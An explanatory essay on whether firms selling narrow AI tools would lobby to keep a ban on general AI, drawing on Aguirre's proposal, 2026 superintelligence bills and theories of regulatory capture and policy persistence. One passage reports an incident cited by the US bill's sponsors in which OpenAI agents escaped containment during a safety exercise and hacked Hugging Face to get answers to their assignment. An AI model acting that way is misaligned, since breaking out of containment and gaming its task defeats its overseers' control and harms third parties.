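# Would companies that sell AI tools lobby to keep general AI banned?

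## What a ban on general AI would prohibit and who would still be in business

Since 2025 campaigners and legislators have proposed banning the most capable AI, systems that could do most human mental work on their own, while leaving more limited AI on the market. Under such a ban companies could still sell software that reads medical scans, predicts the shapes of proteins or helps programmers write code. They would not have to compete with a single system that does all of this and more. Some would probably earn more with the ban than without it, and might want it to last. No country has enacted such a ban, so the evidence on whether these companies would lobby to prolong it, and whether they would succeed, is indirect.

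Whether a ban would be wise is a separate question. A rule can prevent a real danger and also make somebody rich, so we can't judge the size of the danger by who profits.

### Tool AI and general AI

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes distinguishing general AI from tool AI by three properties. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing or checking it. Generality is the breadth of tasks it can handle, including tasks it was not trained for. Intelligence is competence at mental work. General AI, which Aguirre calls AGI, combines all three at or above human level. Tool AI works under human direction and lacks that combination, though it may be very strong on one or two of the properties.

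AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program, predicts protein structures extremely well but is useless for other tasks. A self-driving car acts by itself, but only on the road. A language model that answers questions on any subject but takes no action is both intelligent and general, yet it is still a tool because a person decides what to do with the answer. Aguirre acknowledges that tools can be dangerous, comparing them to a chainsaw and general AI to a pet tiger.

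In March 2025 Aguirre could name no product that fully had all three properties. The closest were agents, systems that take actions as well as giving answers, and he pointed to Deep Research, an OpenAI assistant that carries out long research tasks on the internet on its own. Agents have since become a main product of the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A customer of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can now set a goal and leave the system to plan the steps, write and run code, operate other software and return finished work. People can reasonably disagree about whether these agents meet Aguirre's full standard, which is the level of top human experts at essentially every mental task, but they are much closer to it than anything on sale when he wrote.

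A single product can fall on either side of the line. Aguirre concedes that increasing one of the three properties a lot tends to increase the others, and that developers may struggle to build a very general and capable model that nobody can easily turn into an agent. A model that answers a lawyer's questions is a tool, but it may start to run the practice if it has access to the lawyer's email account and a web browser. Aguirre therefore wants a guarantee for tools with some autonomy, meaning a number for the probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number. He would let developers combine several limited components into one system with wide ability, as long as people can monitor and control the whole system.

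### The proposals and where they stand

Aguirre's essay is a policy plan that no legislature has backed. The Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, and many scientists and public figures signed it. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably.

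Two legislatures now have bills. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reported that the bill would also create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill had no number on the day of its release, according to *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026). *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it does not pass before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced.

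In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbencher to make a short case for a new law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill. The government refused, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), which gave 13 November as the date for the second reading. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were still considering narrower measures on national security. Such bills very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

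The campaign group ControlAI drew up the British bill. The details below come from its published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ in places from the text that Sobel introduced.

| Proposal | Ban | Pause | Still legal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's plan | Superintelligence, through limits on computing power; full general AI, through liability and licensing | None | Tool AI, and general systems below the full standard if licensed | Until developers can make general AI controllable and society decides to allow it |
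| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | None | All other AI | Until both of its conditions hold |
| US bill, as Stan and Roll Call describe it | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Work on the most advanced models | Less advanced AI; later, advanced AI from companies with a federal charter | Ban permanent; pause ends once the new department is staffed and has set rules |
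| UK bill, in ControlAI's draft | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence; automating AI research | None across the board; ministers may suspend particular activities | AI whose developers follow prescribed precautions | No expiry date |

All four proposals would prohibit superintelligence, which usually means AI far beyond human ability, and Aguirre's plan would also prohibit full general AI. The US bill sets a lower threshold for superintelligence than the usual meaning. It covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, which is close to what Aguirre means by full general AI. The UK draft defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security by disabling or evading the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Only Aguirre's plan is strictly a tool-only regime, meaning that the law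 lets companies build and sell tool AI but not general AI. The two bills approach that result through their rules for systems that fall short of superintelligence.

In the British draft those rules concern "precursor skills". The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions against improving an AI system's ability to break into computers, manipulate people into harmful acts, obtain money or develop dangerous technology. Each skill counts only if the system can exercise it without meaningful human direction, so the draft restricts roughly what Aguirre calls autonomy. The money clause covers activity that generates enough revenue for the system to buy infrastructure or hire staff. It could cover an agent that runs a profitable business by itself, which is one of the things investors hope for from general AI. Intentionally automating AI research would carry the same penalties as building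 superintelligence, which are up to life imprisonment for a person and, for a company, a fine of up to £18 million or a tenth of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

Aguirre relies more on financial liability than on criminal law. The makers of a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent would owe compensation for any harm it does, whether or not they were at fault, and in some cases executives would be personally liable. A developer could escape this strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. The seller of a program that only reads X-rays would have little trouble showing this, but it might take years of work for a general agent, and the attempt might still fail. Aguirre expects companies to hold off on building full general AI until they can make it trustworthy.

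The proposals also offer different ways to change how long the restrictions last. A supporter of the Statement could argue indefinitely that scientists have not reached consensus. In the United States, the pause would continue if Congress underfunded the new department or if the rules took years to write. The UK draft has no end date, but it requires the Home Secretary to review the case for the precautions at least every six months and lets ministers add precursor skills by regulation. A company could try to influence any of these points without asking a legislature to keep or repeal the ban itself.

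### A ban would now remove products from sale

When Aguirre wrote, a ban would mostly have blocked things that nobody sold yet. His proposed starting limit on computing power was above what any developer had used. In December 2026 customers are paying for general agents, so a ban could take away existing products as well as block new ones.

How many products the ban would remove depends on the bill's wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first summary from sponsors Sanders and Casar, covered systems that merely "match" people across a broad range of tasks. That wording is more likely to include agents now on sale than the wording reported for the bill as introduced. It is also unclear how the bill treats systems that can deceive people or modify themselves. Roll Call reports that it bans such systems, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department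 to watch. If Roll Call is right, many current models might have to be withdrawn, because it would be hard to prove that a fluent general model cannot deceive anyone. They could stay on sale if Stan is right, though their makers would eventually need a charter.

The sponsors plainly have existing systems in mind. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that they cite an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) states that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

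Frontier labs could stay in business in reduced form. Under Aguirre's plan, a lab could switch off its agent's autonomous functions, sell what remains as a tool, and keep selling coding assistants and scientific software. Narrow-tool firms, which sell only tool AI and have no programme to build general AI, would also stay in business.

### Incumbents, rents and lobbying

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market when a rival product or technology appears. Suppose an incumbent sells hospitals a program for reading X-rays. It takes in $10 million a year, and $8 million would cover its costs, including the return its investors could expect elsewhere. Suppose also that competition from a general AI that reads X-rays just as well would lower the price until the company took in only $8 million. If a ban keeps the general AI out, the other $2 million is rent, which is profit above the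 normal return that a firm earns because a rule excludes competitors. Extra profit from having the best program would not be rent. Another year of the ban is therefore worth up to $2 million to the company.

Lobbying is any organised effort to influence what legislators and officials decide. Companies lobby by meeting these people, suggesting wording for laws, paying trade associations to represent their industry, and funding research or advertising that supports their case. Lobbying is legal in most democracies, and much of it involves giving officials information they would otherwise lack. A company that wants to keep general AI banned could give them true information about the technology's dangers.

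### Three questions

The suspicion that tool companies would keep a ban alive contains three separate claims, and any of them could fail.

Whether a tool firm would profit from the ban depends partly on whether it competes with general AI or relies on it. On the assumptions above, the X-ray company would profit, because general AI is its rival. A firm that builds its product on a frontier lab's model may lose when the lab stops improving that model. The wording of the bills also matters, since a definition could prohibit a firm's own product.

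Firms that profit from a ban might not lobby to keep it, because campaigning costs money and a company may prefer to let others pay. Economic theory can identify the conditions under which firms lobby anyway. Statistical studies show how often protected firms in other industries have spent money on politics. Experiments can isolate a single motive, though usually with small stakes and with volunteers instead of executives. The lobbying record of AI companies since 2023 shows what they ask for with no ban in force, but their interests could change once they had profits that depended on one.

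Lobbying would prolong the ban only if the ban lasted longer than it would have without it. If voters remain afraid of general AI, a ban could stand for decades without any help from industry, and a large lobbying budget would show only that companies wanted it to stand. Models of policy persistence, the tendency of a policy to stay in force because it was once introduced, help to separate these causes. So do the histories of older industries. Dairy farmers, broadcasters and taxi owners all defended rules that held back a newer competitor, and enough time has passed to see when those rules were weakened or repealed and who was lobbying at the time. The main weakness of the comparison is that people fear losing control of general AI, and nobody feared that about margarine or cable television. A ban on general AI might therefore last longer than those rules did for reasons unrelated to the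 firms it protects.

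## Theories of why firms ask for regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought that companies seek out regulation that benefits them. For much of the twentieth century, most economists had instead treated regulation as a remedy for failing markets and assumed that governments applied it for the public's benefit. On that view, a tool firm that profited from a ban on general AI would do so by luck. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) traces Stigler's doubts about this view to a study of electricity companies, in which he and Claire Friedland found no evidence that regulation lowered prices for customers. He wanted to know why such regulation existed and why it lasted.

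In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the rules that govern them, and that these rules mainly benefit the industries. He counted burdensome rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions.

### What an industry can get and what it pays

A government can compel people, which no company can. Stigler listed four ways an industry might want a government to use that power: paying the industry subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitutes for its product, and fixing prices. Newcomers would claim a share of any cash subsidy, so an industry may prefer another kind of help. Limits on oil imports, for example, cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and Stigler estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Refiners still preferred the limits because they would have had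 to split the cash with anyone who opened a refinery.

A ban on general AI would hold back a substitute for AI tools. Stigler tested his theory on another new substitute, the long-distance truck, which was taking business from the railroads in the 1920s and 1930s. By the early 1930s, every state limited the weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail journey was long, since trucks competed less well on long hauls. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Good roads are a reason to allow heavy trucks even without lobbying. The link between longer rail journeys and looser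 limits is harder to explain without the railroads' influence, although a correlation among 48 states can't rule out other causes.

A ban on general AI wouldn't stop new companies from selling AI tools, so existing tool firms would still face competition. Stigler saw the same problem with tariffs, which keep out foreign goods but usually let new domestic producers compete the extra profit away, unless the industry depends on something scarce, such as land with oil under it. The X-ray company that earns $2 million a year in rent would attract imitators. It could keep the money only if it had something they couldn't easily get, perhaps a large archive of labelled scans or long contracts with hospitals. Tool firms without such an advantage might only decline more slowly under the ban, or might also want a rule that made it harder to enter the tool business.

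In return, Stigler wrote, an industry gives a political party "votes and resources". The resources include campaign donations, fund-raising by executives and jobs for party workers. The industry doesn't get exactly what it wants, because politicians also look after its smaller members and outsiders. Under the oil import limits, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%.

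### Why a few firms can beat millions of customers

Suppose a ban earns each of twenty firms an extra $2 million a year and raises health care costs for each of 200 million people by 25 cents a year. The public loses $50 million a year, while the firms gain $40 million. A person has little reason to spend an afternoon studying X-ray software to save 25 cents. Economists call this rational ignorance. Each firm has a strong reason to stay informed because it has $2 million a year at stake.

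The firms still have to agree on who pays, and each would benefit from a successful campaign even if the other nineteen paid for it. This is known as the free-rider problem. Stigler drew here on the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which explained why small groups handle the problem better than large ones. In a small group, one member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify paying the whole cost. None of the twenty firms would fund a $5 million campaign alone, but a firm with half the market and $20 million a year to gain would do so.

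Stigler called the idea that concentrated industries can spend more on lobbying only a plausible conjecture. He found modest support for it in statistics on eleven licensed occupations, including barbers and veterinarians. He estimated how an occupation's size and its concentration in cities related to the year each state began licensing it. Nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected, but he conceded that the results were "not robust".

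Sam Peltzman, a Chicago colleague of Stigler's, saw the logic at work in Washington. In 1970–71 he served on a government committee that wanted more competition in trucking and rail freight. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against the plan. The railroads and the companies that shipped goods stood to gain from it but did not lobby for it. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, killed the plan. He told the committee that most members had truckers and a union branch in their districts. Ford revived the plan as president a few years later, and Congress enacted all of it within five years, as Peltzman recalls in Lancieri and colleagues.

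A ban on general AI fits poorly with the usual picture of a few organised producers facing scattered consumers. It would hurt frontier labs and their large business customers, who have plenty of money and good reason to stay informed. Stigler expected an industry to struggle when its opponents were also few, rich and organised. He found that states with more livestock began licensing veterinarians later, presumably because farmers resisted paying more. Tool firms might therefore lose to opponents such as Google even if they easily outspent the public.

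Peltzman also corrected the theory in a 1976 article, which modelled a politician who loses votes as the price consumers pay rises and gains backing as the industry's profit rises. The politician chooses the price that maximizes overall support. This price is always below the one that would maximize the industry's profit, because a small cut from that level barely reduces profit but pleases every consumer.

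Frightened voters and companies that sell AI tools might both want a ban on general AI, and a politician could satisfy both. But they would disagree about the ban's drawbacks. If patients learned that general AI could design treatments that AI tools could not, the politician in Peltzman's model would keep the ban popular by adding an exception for medicine, and companies selling medical tools would be the first to lose their protection.

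### Rules that cost a firm money and still pay

A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a new safety rule adds $1 to a large firm's cost for each scan it reads and $3 to the cost of its smaller rivals, who have fewer scans over which to spread the cost of the paperwork. If the rivals raise their prices by $2 and lose some customers, the large firm can also charge $2 more and earn an extra $1 a scan.

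Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Peltzman's example of a rule that favors large firms, the US Food and Drug Administration's requirement that companies prove new drugs are safe and effective. Large companies can afford the trials much more easily than small ones can, but patients may still be better off with the requirement.

A tool-only regime would probably need rules of this kind, because someone would have to check that products sold as tools are not general AI. An established company could hire a team to produce the safety guarantees that Aguirre wants from tools with some autonomy, while a start-up with five employees might give up. The checks would then protect established tool firms from new ones, which the ban on general AI would not do by itself.

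### Bootleggers and Baptists

None of this explains why a company would talk about safety when it wants profit. The best-known explanation comes from Bruce Yandle, an economist who joined the US government's Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976. He reviewed proposed regulations and expected to teach regulators how to achieve their goals more cheaply. He was surprised to find that some people in the affected industries feared he would get rid of costly rules.

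In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle compared industries that seek regulation to bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally in the American South. Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they had no legal competition on those days. Licensed sellers can also benefit from limits on alcohol sales. In Arkansas, liquor stores in counties that allowed alcohol sales sided with religious leaders against statewide legalisation, which would have let competitors open in nearby dry counties.

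The Baptists contribute a public reason for the law. Companies look bad when they ask for protection, as Horpedahl notes in *Not So Unlikely Coalitions*, and legislators can't easily defend a vote by saying it enriches a donor. The bootleggers contribute money, some of it from their profits from the law. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), argued that lasting social regulation needs both groups. He added that the Baptists help enforce the law by watching for violations and complaining about them, at no cost to the bootleggers.

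Politicians like the pairing of bootleggers and Baptists because they can accept the bootleggers' support while giving voters a moral reason to approve. Officials like simple rules that apply to everyone because such rules are easy to enforce and leave little room for embarrassing mistakes, even if they cost society more than subtler ones. A ban on general AI is simpler to announce than a system of taxes and insurance that varies with risk, but officials would find it hard to enforce without a clear definition of general AI.

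Yandle advises reading the details of a rule, because Baptists may care only about its broad aim, while bootleggers need a particular version. The bootleggers wanted a ban on Sunday sales but would have opposed a ban on Sunday drinking. Similarly, the US Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. This suited eastern mines that produced high-sulphur coal, because it took away the advantage of cleaner western coal. A limit on emissions would have let plants choose the cheaper way to clean the air.

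Yandle also pointed to rules that treat new facilities more strictly than old ones, and to grandfather clauses, which exempt whatever already exists. Logging limits that protected the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s similarly helped Weyerhaeuser, a timber company. It restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, while the rules closed more than five million acres of federal forest. Lumber prices rose sharply, and the company's profit for one quarter reached $86.6 million, 81% more than a year earlier. The limits may have been necessary to protect the owls, but Weyerhaeuser also had a financial reason to accept them.

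A law against general AI could include comparable details, such as an exemption for tools already on sale, a requirement to use one company's monitoring software, or a limit on computing power set just above what the largest tool firms need. A campaigner worried about loss of control would have no obvious reason to want any of them.

### How a safety argument and a commercial one could merge

Yandle's coalition doesn't require a secret meeting. He and Adam Smith, his grandson and also an economist, distinguished four patterns in a 2014 book. Carolina Journal's *Bootleggers, Baptists cause economic losses* summarises them:

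| Pattern | What happens | What it could look like under a tool-only regime |
|---|---|---|
| Covert | Companies adopt the moral language themselves | A trade association for tool firms warns about loss of control |
| Non-cooperative | Both groups seek the same rule separately | A safety charity and a medical software company each defend the ban without contact |
| Cooperative | Companies support the moral group directly | The software company funds the charity's research |
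| Coordinated | Politicians assemble the coalition | A minister invites both to design a licensing system |

The categories are loose enough that Carolina Journal files President Obama's health-care law under coordination, while Sloboda (2017), in a review of *Bootleggers and Baptists*, files it under cooperation. For a tool-only regime, the important difference is whether either group would behave differently without the other. A charity that merely wants the same law as a company would still campaign if the company went bankrupt, but it might not if the company had been paying half its salaries. Art Carden, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, notes that moral groups can be genuine grassroots movements, live on companies' donations, or be invented by the companies.

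A charity and a tool firm that support the ban separately could come to share one position through small, respectable steps. The charity might need an engineer to tell a parliamentary committee that general agents are hard to control, and the firm supplies one, who testifies truthfully. The firm then offers its expertise to help draft the definition of a permitted tool, and describes the sort of product it sells. It also donates to the charity, whose staff come to know and trust its executives. Some years later, the charity cites the firm's research in opposing an amendment that would allow tightly controlled general AI. By then, its staff may not be able to tell how much of their view came from the evidence and how much from the firm.

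People inside the firm may be sincere too. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw the review of US federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, writes in Lancieri and colleagues that officials' beliefs often depend on what they want to believe and on who informs them. The same is presumably true of executives. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Yandle's theory to AI safety rules and accepts that such alliances "need not be cynical", because people in an industry may share the campaigners' fears.

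As long as safety and profit recommend the same thing, a sincere company and a greedy one will behave alike. The informative cases are those in which one of the two motives would lead a firm to act differently:

| Situation | Sincere support | Mixed support | Purely commercial support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proposed rule would make the firm's own tools safer but less profitable | Backs the rule | Backs it but asks for easier terms | Fights it |
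| Another policy would be as safe and let competitors in | Accepts it | Accepts it only if the evidence is very strong | Defends the ban |
| Developers meet the law's conditions for controllable general AI | Agrees to lift the ban | Asks for further tests, then agrees | Invents new conditions |
| The firm decides to build general AI itself | Continues to support the ban | Supports a looser ban | Wants repeal |

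One such choice is weak evidence of a firm's motives, because a sincere firm could reject new safety evidence that is bad, and one acting for commercial reasons could accept a rule that is cheap to follow in order to look responsible. A pattern over several years would be more convincing, particularly if the firm changed its public position to suit each new business plan.

### Telling capture from honest agreement

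Critics say the theory is too easy to confirm, because almost every rule benefits somebody. The economist Roger Noll warned for this reason that it risked becoming a tautology. Stigler had left the theory open to this criticism by arguing that researchers should deduce a law's true purpose from its effects. By that reasoning, if a tool firm profits from a ban on general AI, its profit was the purpose of the ban, even if legislators had never heard of the firm.

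Sunstein calls Stigler's general claim false. For example, car makers strenuously opposed a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras and that officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year. He agrees that companies sometimes seek rules to hold back competitors, but would judge even those rules by their costs and benefits. A critic in Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* objects that Yandle's original article left out voters. That omission is serious here because a ban on general AI could rest largely on public fear.

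The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss have proposed a stricter standard. In Carpenter and Moss (2014), *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, they define capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward an industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

- describe what the public interest requires, in a way that evidence could prove wrong;
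- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
- show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Showing that firms wanted a regulation and profited from it doesn't prove that they captured the regulator. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and scholars commonly blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter report in *Conclusion* that a closer look at the record found "essentially zero" evidence of capture. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, to keep costs down and reception clear. A ban on general AI with broad public support could likewise benefit companies that sell AI tools, even if they had done nothing to bring it about.

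Describing the public interest is the hardest part of applying the standard to general AI, because experts disagree about how dangerous general AI would be. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using a statute's stated aims as a stand-in for the public interest. If a law said that the ban should end once independent tests showed that developers could control general AI, researchers could check whether developers had passed the tests, whether the ban continued anyway, and whether tool firms had lobbied to keep it. Researchers wouldn't have to agree on how dangerous general AI was when it was banned. The method would fail if tool firms had written the conditions for ending the ban.

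Carpenter and Moss also separate weak capture from strong capture. Roughly, capture is weak if a rule's benefits still exceed its ordinary costs plus the harm added by industry influence, and strong if they fall short. Suppose a ban prevents harm worth 100 and costs 60. If tool firms widen it enough to add 20 in harm, the public still gains 20, and legislators should narrow the ban. If the firms keep it going so long that the added harm reaches 50, the public loses 10 and would be better off without the ban. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. They also think that companies now spend more effort on weakening rules than on using them against competitors, so frontier labs could win a repeal that harms the public, just as tool firms could win a harmful extension.

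Defenders of the older theories reply that this standard clears too many companies, since few executives write down that they intend to mislead a regulator. Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss some real cases, but consider false accusations the more common mistake. They are probably right about published claims of capture, but a legislator deciding whom to trust on a ban can't always wait for that much proof, and would be sensible to ask who pays a witness.

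Peltzman gives up more of Stigler's argument. He concedes in Lancieri and colleagues that industries often, perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, and that economists have no good theory of when regulation begins or ends. He still expects companies to have a prominent say in how it operates once it exists. Susan Dudley, a former head of the office that Sunstein later ran, argues there that the theory explains the form of a rule better than its timing. Evidence could disprove this version, which answers part of Noll's complaint. It would be wrong about AI if tool firms had years of access to the officials running a ban and the rules still contained no exemptions or requirements that favoured them.

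Dudley also found that companies can dislike regulation in general and still defend particular rules. Drawing on her years in government, she observes in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that business and moral groups often join to resist individual acts of deregulation. A company that sells AI tools might therefore argue against a ban on general AI today but oppose repealing it ten years after it passes, especially if the company has by then spent heavily to comply.

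## Models of why a ban outlasts its reasons

A company that opposed a ban on general AI might later defend it. The usual explanation is that a policy creates a group of beneficiaries, who then lobby to keep it. In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris (1995) object that this leaves out the main step. If tool firms are rich and organised enough to keep a ban, they were presumably rich and organised enough to win it themselves. The ban would then be in force today even if safety campaigners had never won it.

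Coate and Morris argue that a policy can outlast its reasons because companies spend money to take advantage of it. Much of this spending is sunk, meaning that the companies can't recover it if the policy ends, so they have more to lose from repeal than they once had to gain from enactment.

### A firm that moves into the protected business

Coate and Morris's model has two periods and one company. Suppose the company can either sell AI tools that read X-rays or service X-ray machines. Servicing earns 70 a period with or without a ban on general AI. Selling tools earns 100 with a ban and 40 without one. Each switch between the two businesses costs the company 20, which Coate and Morris call s, for retraining staff and finding customers.

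In the first period, the ban may protect the public from a real danger. By the second, developers have learned to control general AI, so the ban gives the public no protection and costs it 90 in higher prices and missed uses of the technology. A policymaker decides whether to have a ban in the second period. She cares about her own gain and about the combined wealth of the company and the public, and she would sacrifice up to γ units of that wealth to gain one unit for herself. The company can offer her a payment, such as a campaign donation or a bribe, and nobody else lobbies.

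| At the start of the second period | The company services machines | The company sells tools |
|---|---|---|
| Its profit with a ban | 100 − 20 = 80 | 100 |
| Its profit without a ban | 70 | 70 − 20 = 50 |
| The most it would pay for a ban | 10 | 50 |
| Combined wealth with a ban | 80 − 90 = −10 | 100 − 90 = 10 |
| Combined wealth without a ban | 70 | 50 |
| Wealth lost through a ban | 80 | 40 |
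| Payment the policymaker needs | 80/γ | 40/γ |
| The company gets a ban if | γ is above 8 | γ is above 0.8 |

The ban is worth 40 (2s) more to the company if it already sells tools, because it has already paid s = 20 to enter the tool business and would have to pay another 20 to leave. The policymaker also asks for less, because she counts the cost of leaving as a loss to society.

If γ is below 0.8, she refuses a ban in either case. If γ is above 8, the company can buy a ban even where there was none before, as Coate and Morris's objection supposes. Between these values, there is a ban in the second period only if the company was selling tools in the first.

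That depends on the earlier law and on where the company started. A company that starts out servicing machines enters the tool business in the first period only if there is a ban and γ is above 1. At lower values of γ, the payment it would have to make later would use up its gain. For this company, introducing the ban determines the later policy when γ is between 1 and 8.

A company that already sells tools is harder to drive out of that market. If γ is 4 and there is no ban, it can accept a profit of 40 in the first period, then pay 10 for a ban in the second and earn 100. That totals 130, more than the 120 it would make by leaving. In this case lobbying produces the ban without an earlier one, and an earlier ban changes the outcome only when γ is between 0.8 and 2. Many of the firms that would benefit from a real ban already sell tools, so they are closer to this case.

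The same logic can end a ban. Suppose a foreign government persuades the policymaker to suspend it for one period while the company is selling tools. If γ is below 2, the company switches to servicing machines, and by the next period a ban is worth only 10 to it, so the ban does not return. Coate and Morris had in mind lenders such as the World Bank, which make loans on condition that a government reforms its economy.

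Coate and Morris show that politicians may also reject a policy that would benefit everyone for one period because they expect it to remain after it has become harmful. A legislator who doubts that a ban on general AI will end may therefore vote against it, so campaigners who want a ban only until developers can control general AI have a practical reason to plan how the ban will end.

The persistence of policies is well documented. In *How long do policy changes matter?*, Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900. He compared measures that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, which is a good test because luck often decides close votes. Passing a referendum made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. The result fits Coate and Morris's model, but laws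 could also last because voters stop paying attention to them.

Coate and Morris mention other possible causes. People may fight harder to keep something than they did to get it. The beneficiaries of a policy can also learn from it who else benefits, which makes it easier for them to organise. A medical software company and a maker of legal research tools may have little contact now, but under a ban they would attend the same licensing hearings. Uncertainty can protect a policy too. If most workers would gain from general AI but none of them knows who the losers will be, a majority may vote to keep the ban.

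### The transitional gains trap

Firms can defend a ban fiercely even if they earn no more than an ordinary profit from it. In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock (1975) argued that many government programmes that seem designed to help an industry leave its members no better off than other people because the gains went to whoever was in the industry when the programme began.

Suppose a tool-only regime issues a fixed number of licences to sell X-ray tools, and each licence brings its owner $2 million a year in rent. If investors expect a 10% return, a licence will sell for about $20 million. A company that received its licence for free can sell it and keep the money, while the buyer earns only the normal 10%. Repeal would make the licence worthless and could bankrupt a buyer who had borrowed to pay for it. The buyer therefore has a strong reason to lobby against repeal, despite never having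 received a windfall. Taxi medallions, the transferable permits that New York cabs need, are the standard example.

A ban could create the same trap without licences. Investors who paid more for a tool firm's shares because they expected the ban to last would lose money if it ended. By then, the founders who made the original gain might have sold their shares to pension funds, which legislators would find harder to ignore.

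The political economist Donald Wittman finds the trap puzzling. If a policy does more harm than good, the people it harms should be able to pay its beneficiaries to give it up. Lecture notes by the economist Bryan Caplan illustrate this with an example of rent control that gives 1,000 tenants $1 each and costs 20 landlords $100 each. The landlords could pay every tenant $1.50 to end it and still save $500 in total. Likewise, ending the ban in the model's second period would bring the public 90 and cost the tool company 50. If the public paid the company 60, both would be better off.

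Such deals are rare partly because voters dislike them. *No transitional gains traps?* (2012), a post on the blog Offsetting Behaviour, describes a plan to abolish Canada's dairy quotas and import tariffs and compensate farmers with a tax on milk. Milk would cost less than before even with the tax, but a newspaper reader objected that the plan would make dairy "even more expensive". In *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, Tullock (1986) thought open cash payments to organised groups were too blatant to pass in a democracy. Voters might accept years of higher prices for medical software but reject a single payment to the companies that sell it.

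Tool firms might also distrust the buyout offer. Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, argues that owners of a rent have no reason to expect compensation once they have given up the power that produced it. A government could reassure the firms by borrowing the money and paying them on the day of repeal. Taxpayers have the opposite worry, that the government might pay the farmers off and later rescue them again. According to the Canadian post, this is the best argument against a buyout.

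Politicians may not want a final settlement either. Holcombe (2019), in *Transitional gains and rent extraction*, suggests that they can deliberately create such gains to extract payments. A legislator who could threaten every few years to end the ban might collect donations from tool firms each time, and a buyout would end those donations.

### When the beneficiaries are voters

Twenty tool firms have money but very few votes, while the people who work with their products could cast millions. Krusell and Rios-Rull (1992), in *Choosing Not To Grow*, modelled an economy without lobbying in which a majority may still vote to prohibit new technology.

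People in the model work for three periods. Someone who spends the first two working with a single technology can spend the third managing others who use it. In each period, everyone votes on whether the young may learn a newer and more productive technology. The young always vote yes. Managers vote no because they earn more when more young people work under them, and people training to be managers usually vote no too. Older workers without this training usually vote yes, because young people who leave to study stop competing with them for jobs.

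Krusell and Rios-Rull worked through an example with nine voters, three in each generation. The 28 possible starting points differed in how many of the older people had which skills. From 16 of them, the economy ended with a permanent ban, and from the other 12 it grew forever. Every path that included even one vote for a ban ended in stagnation. Imposing a ban for one period on the growing economy stopped growth for good, but lifting the ban for one period in the stagnant economy only delayed its return. Suspending a ban would therefore be a much weaker remedy here than in Coate and Morris's model.

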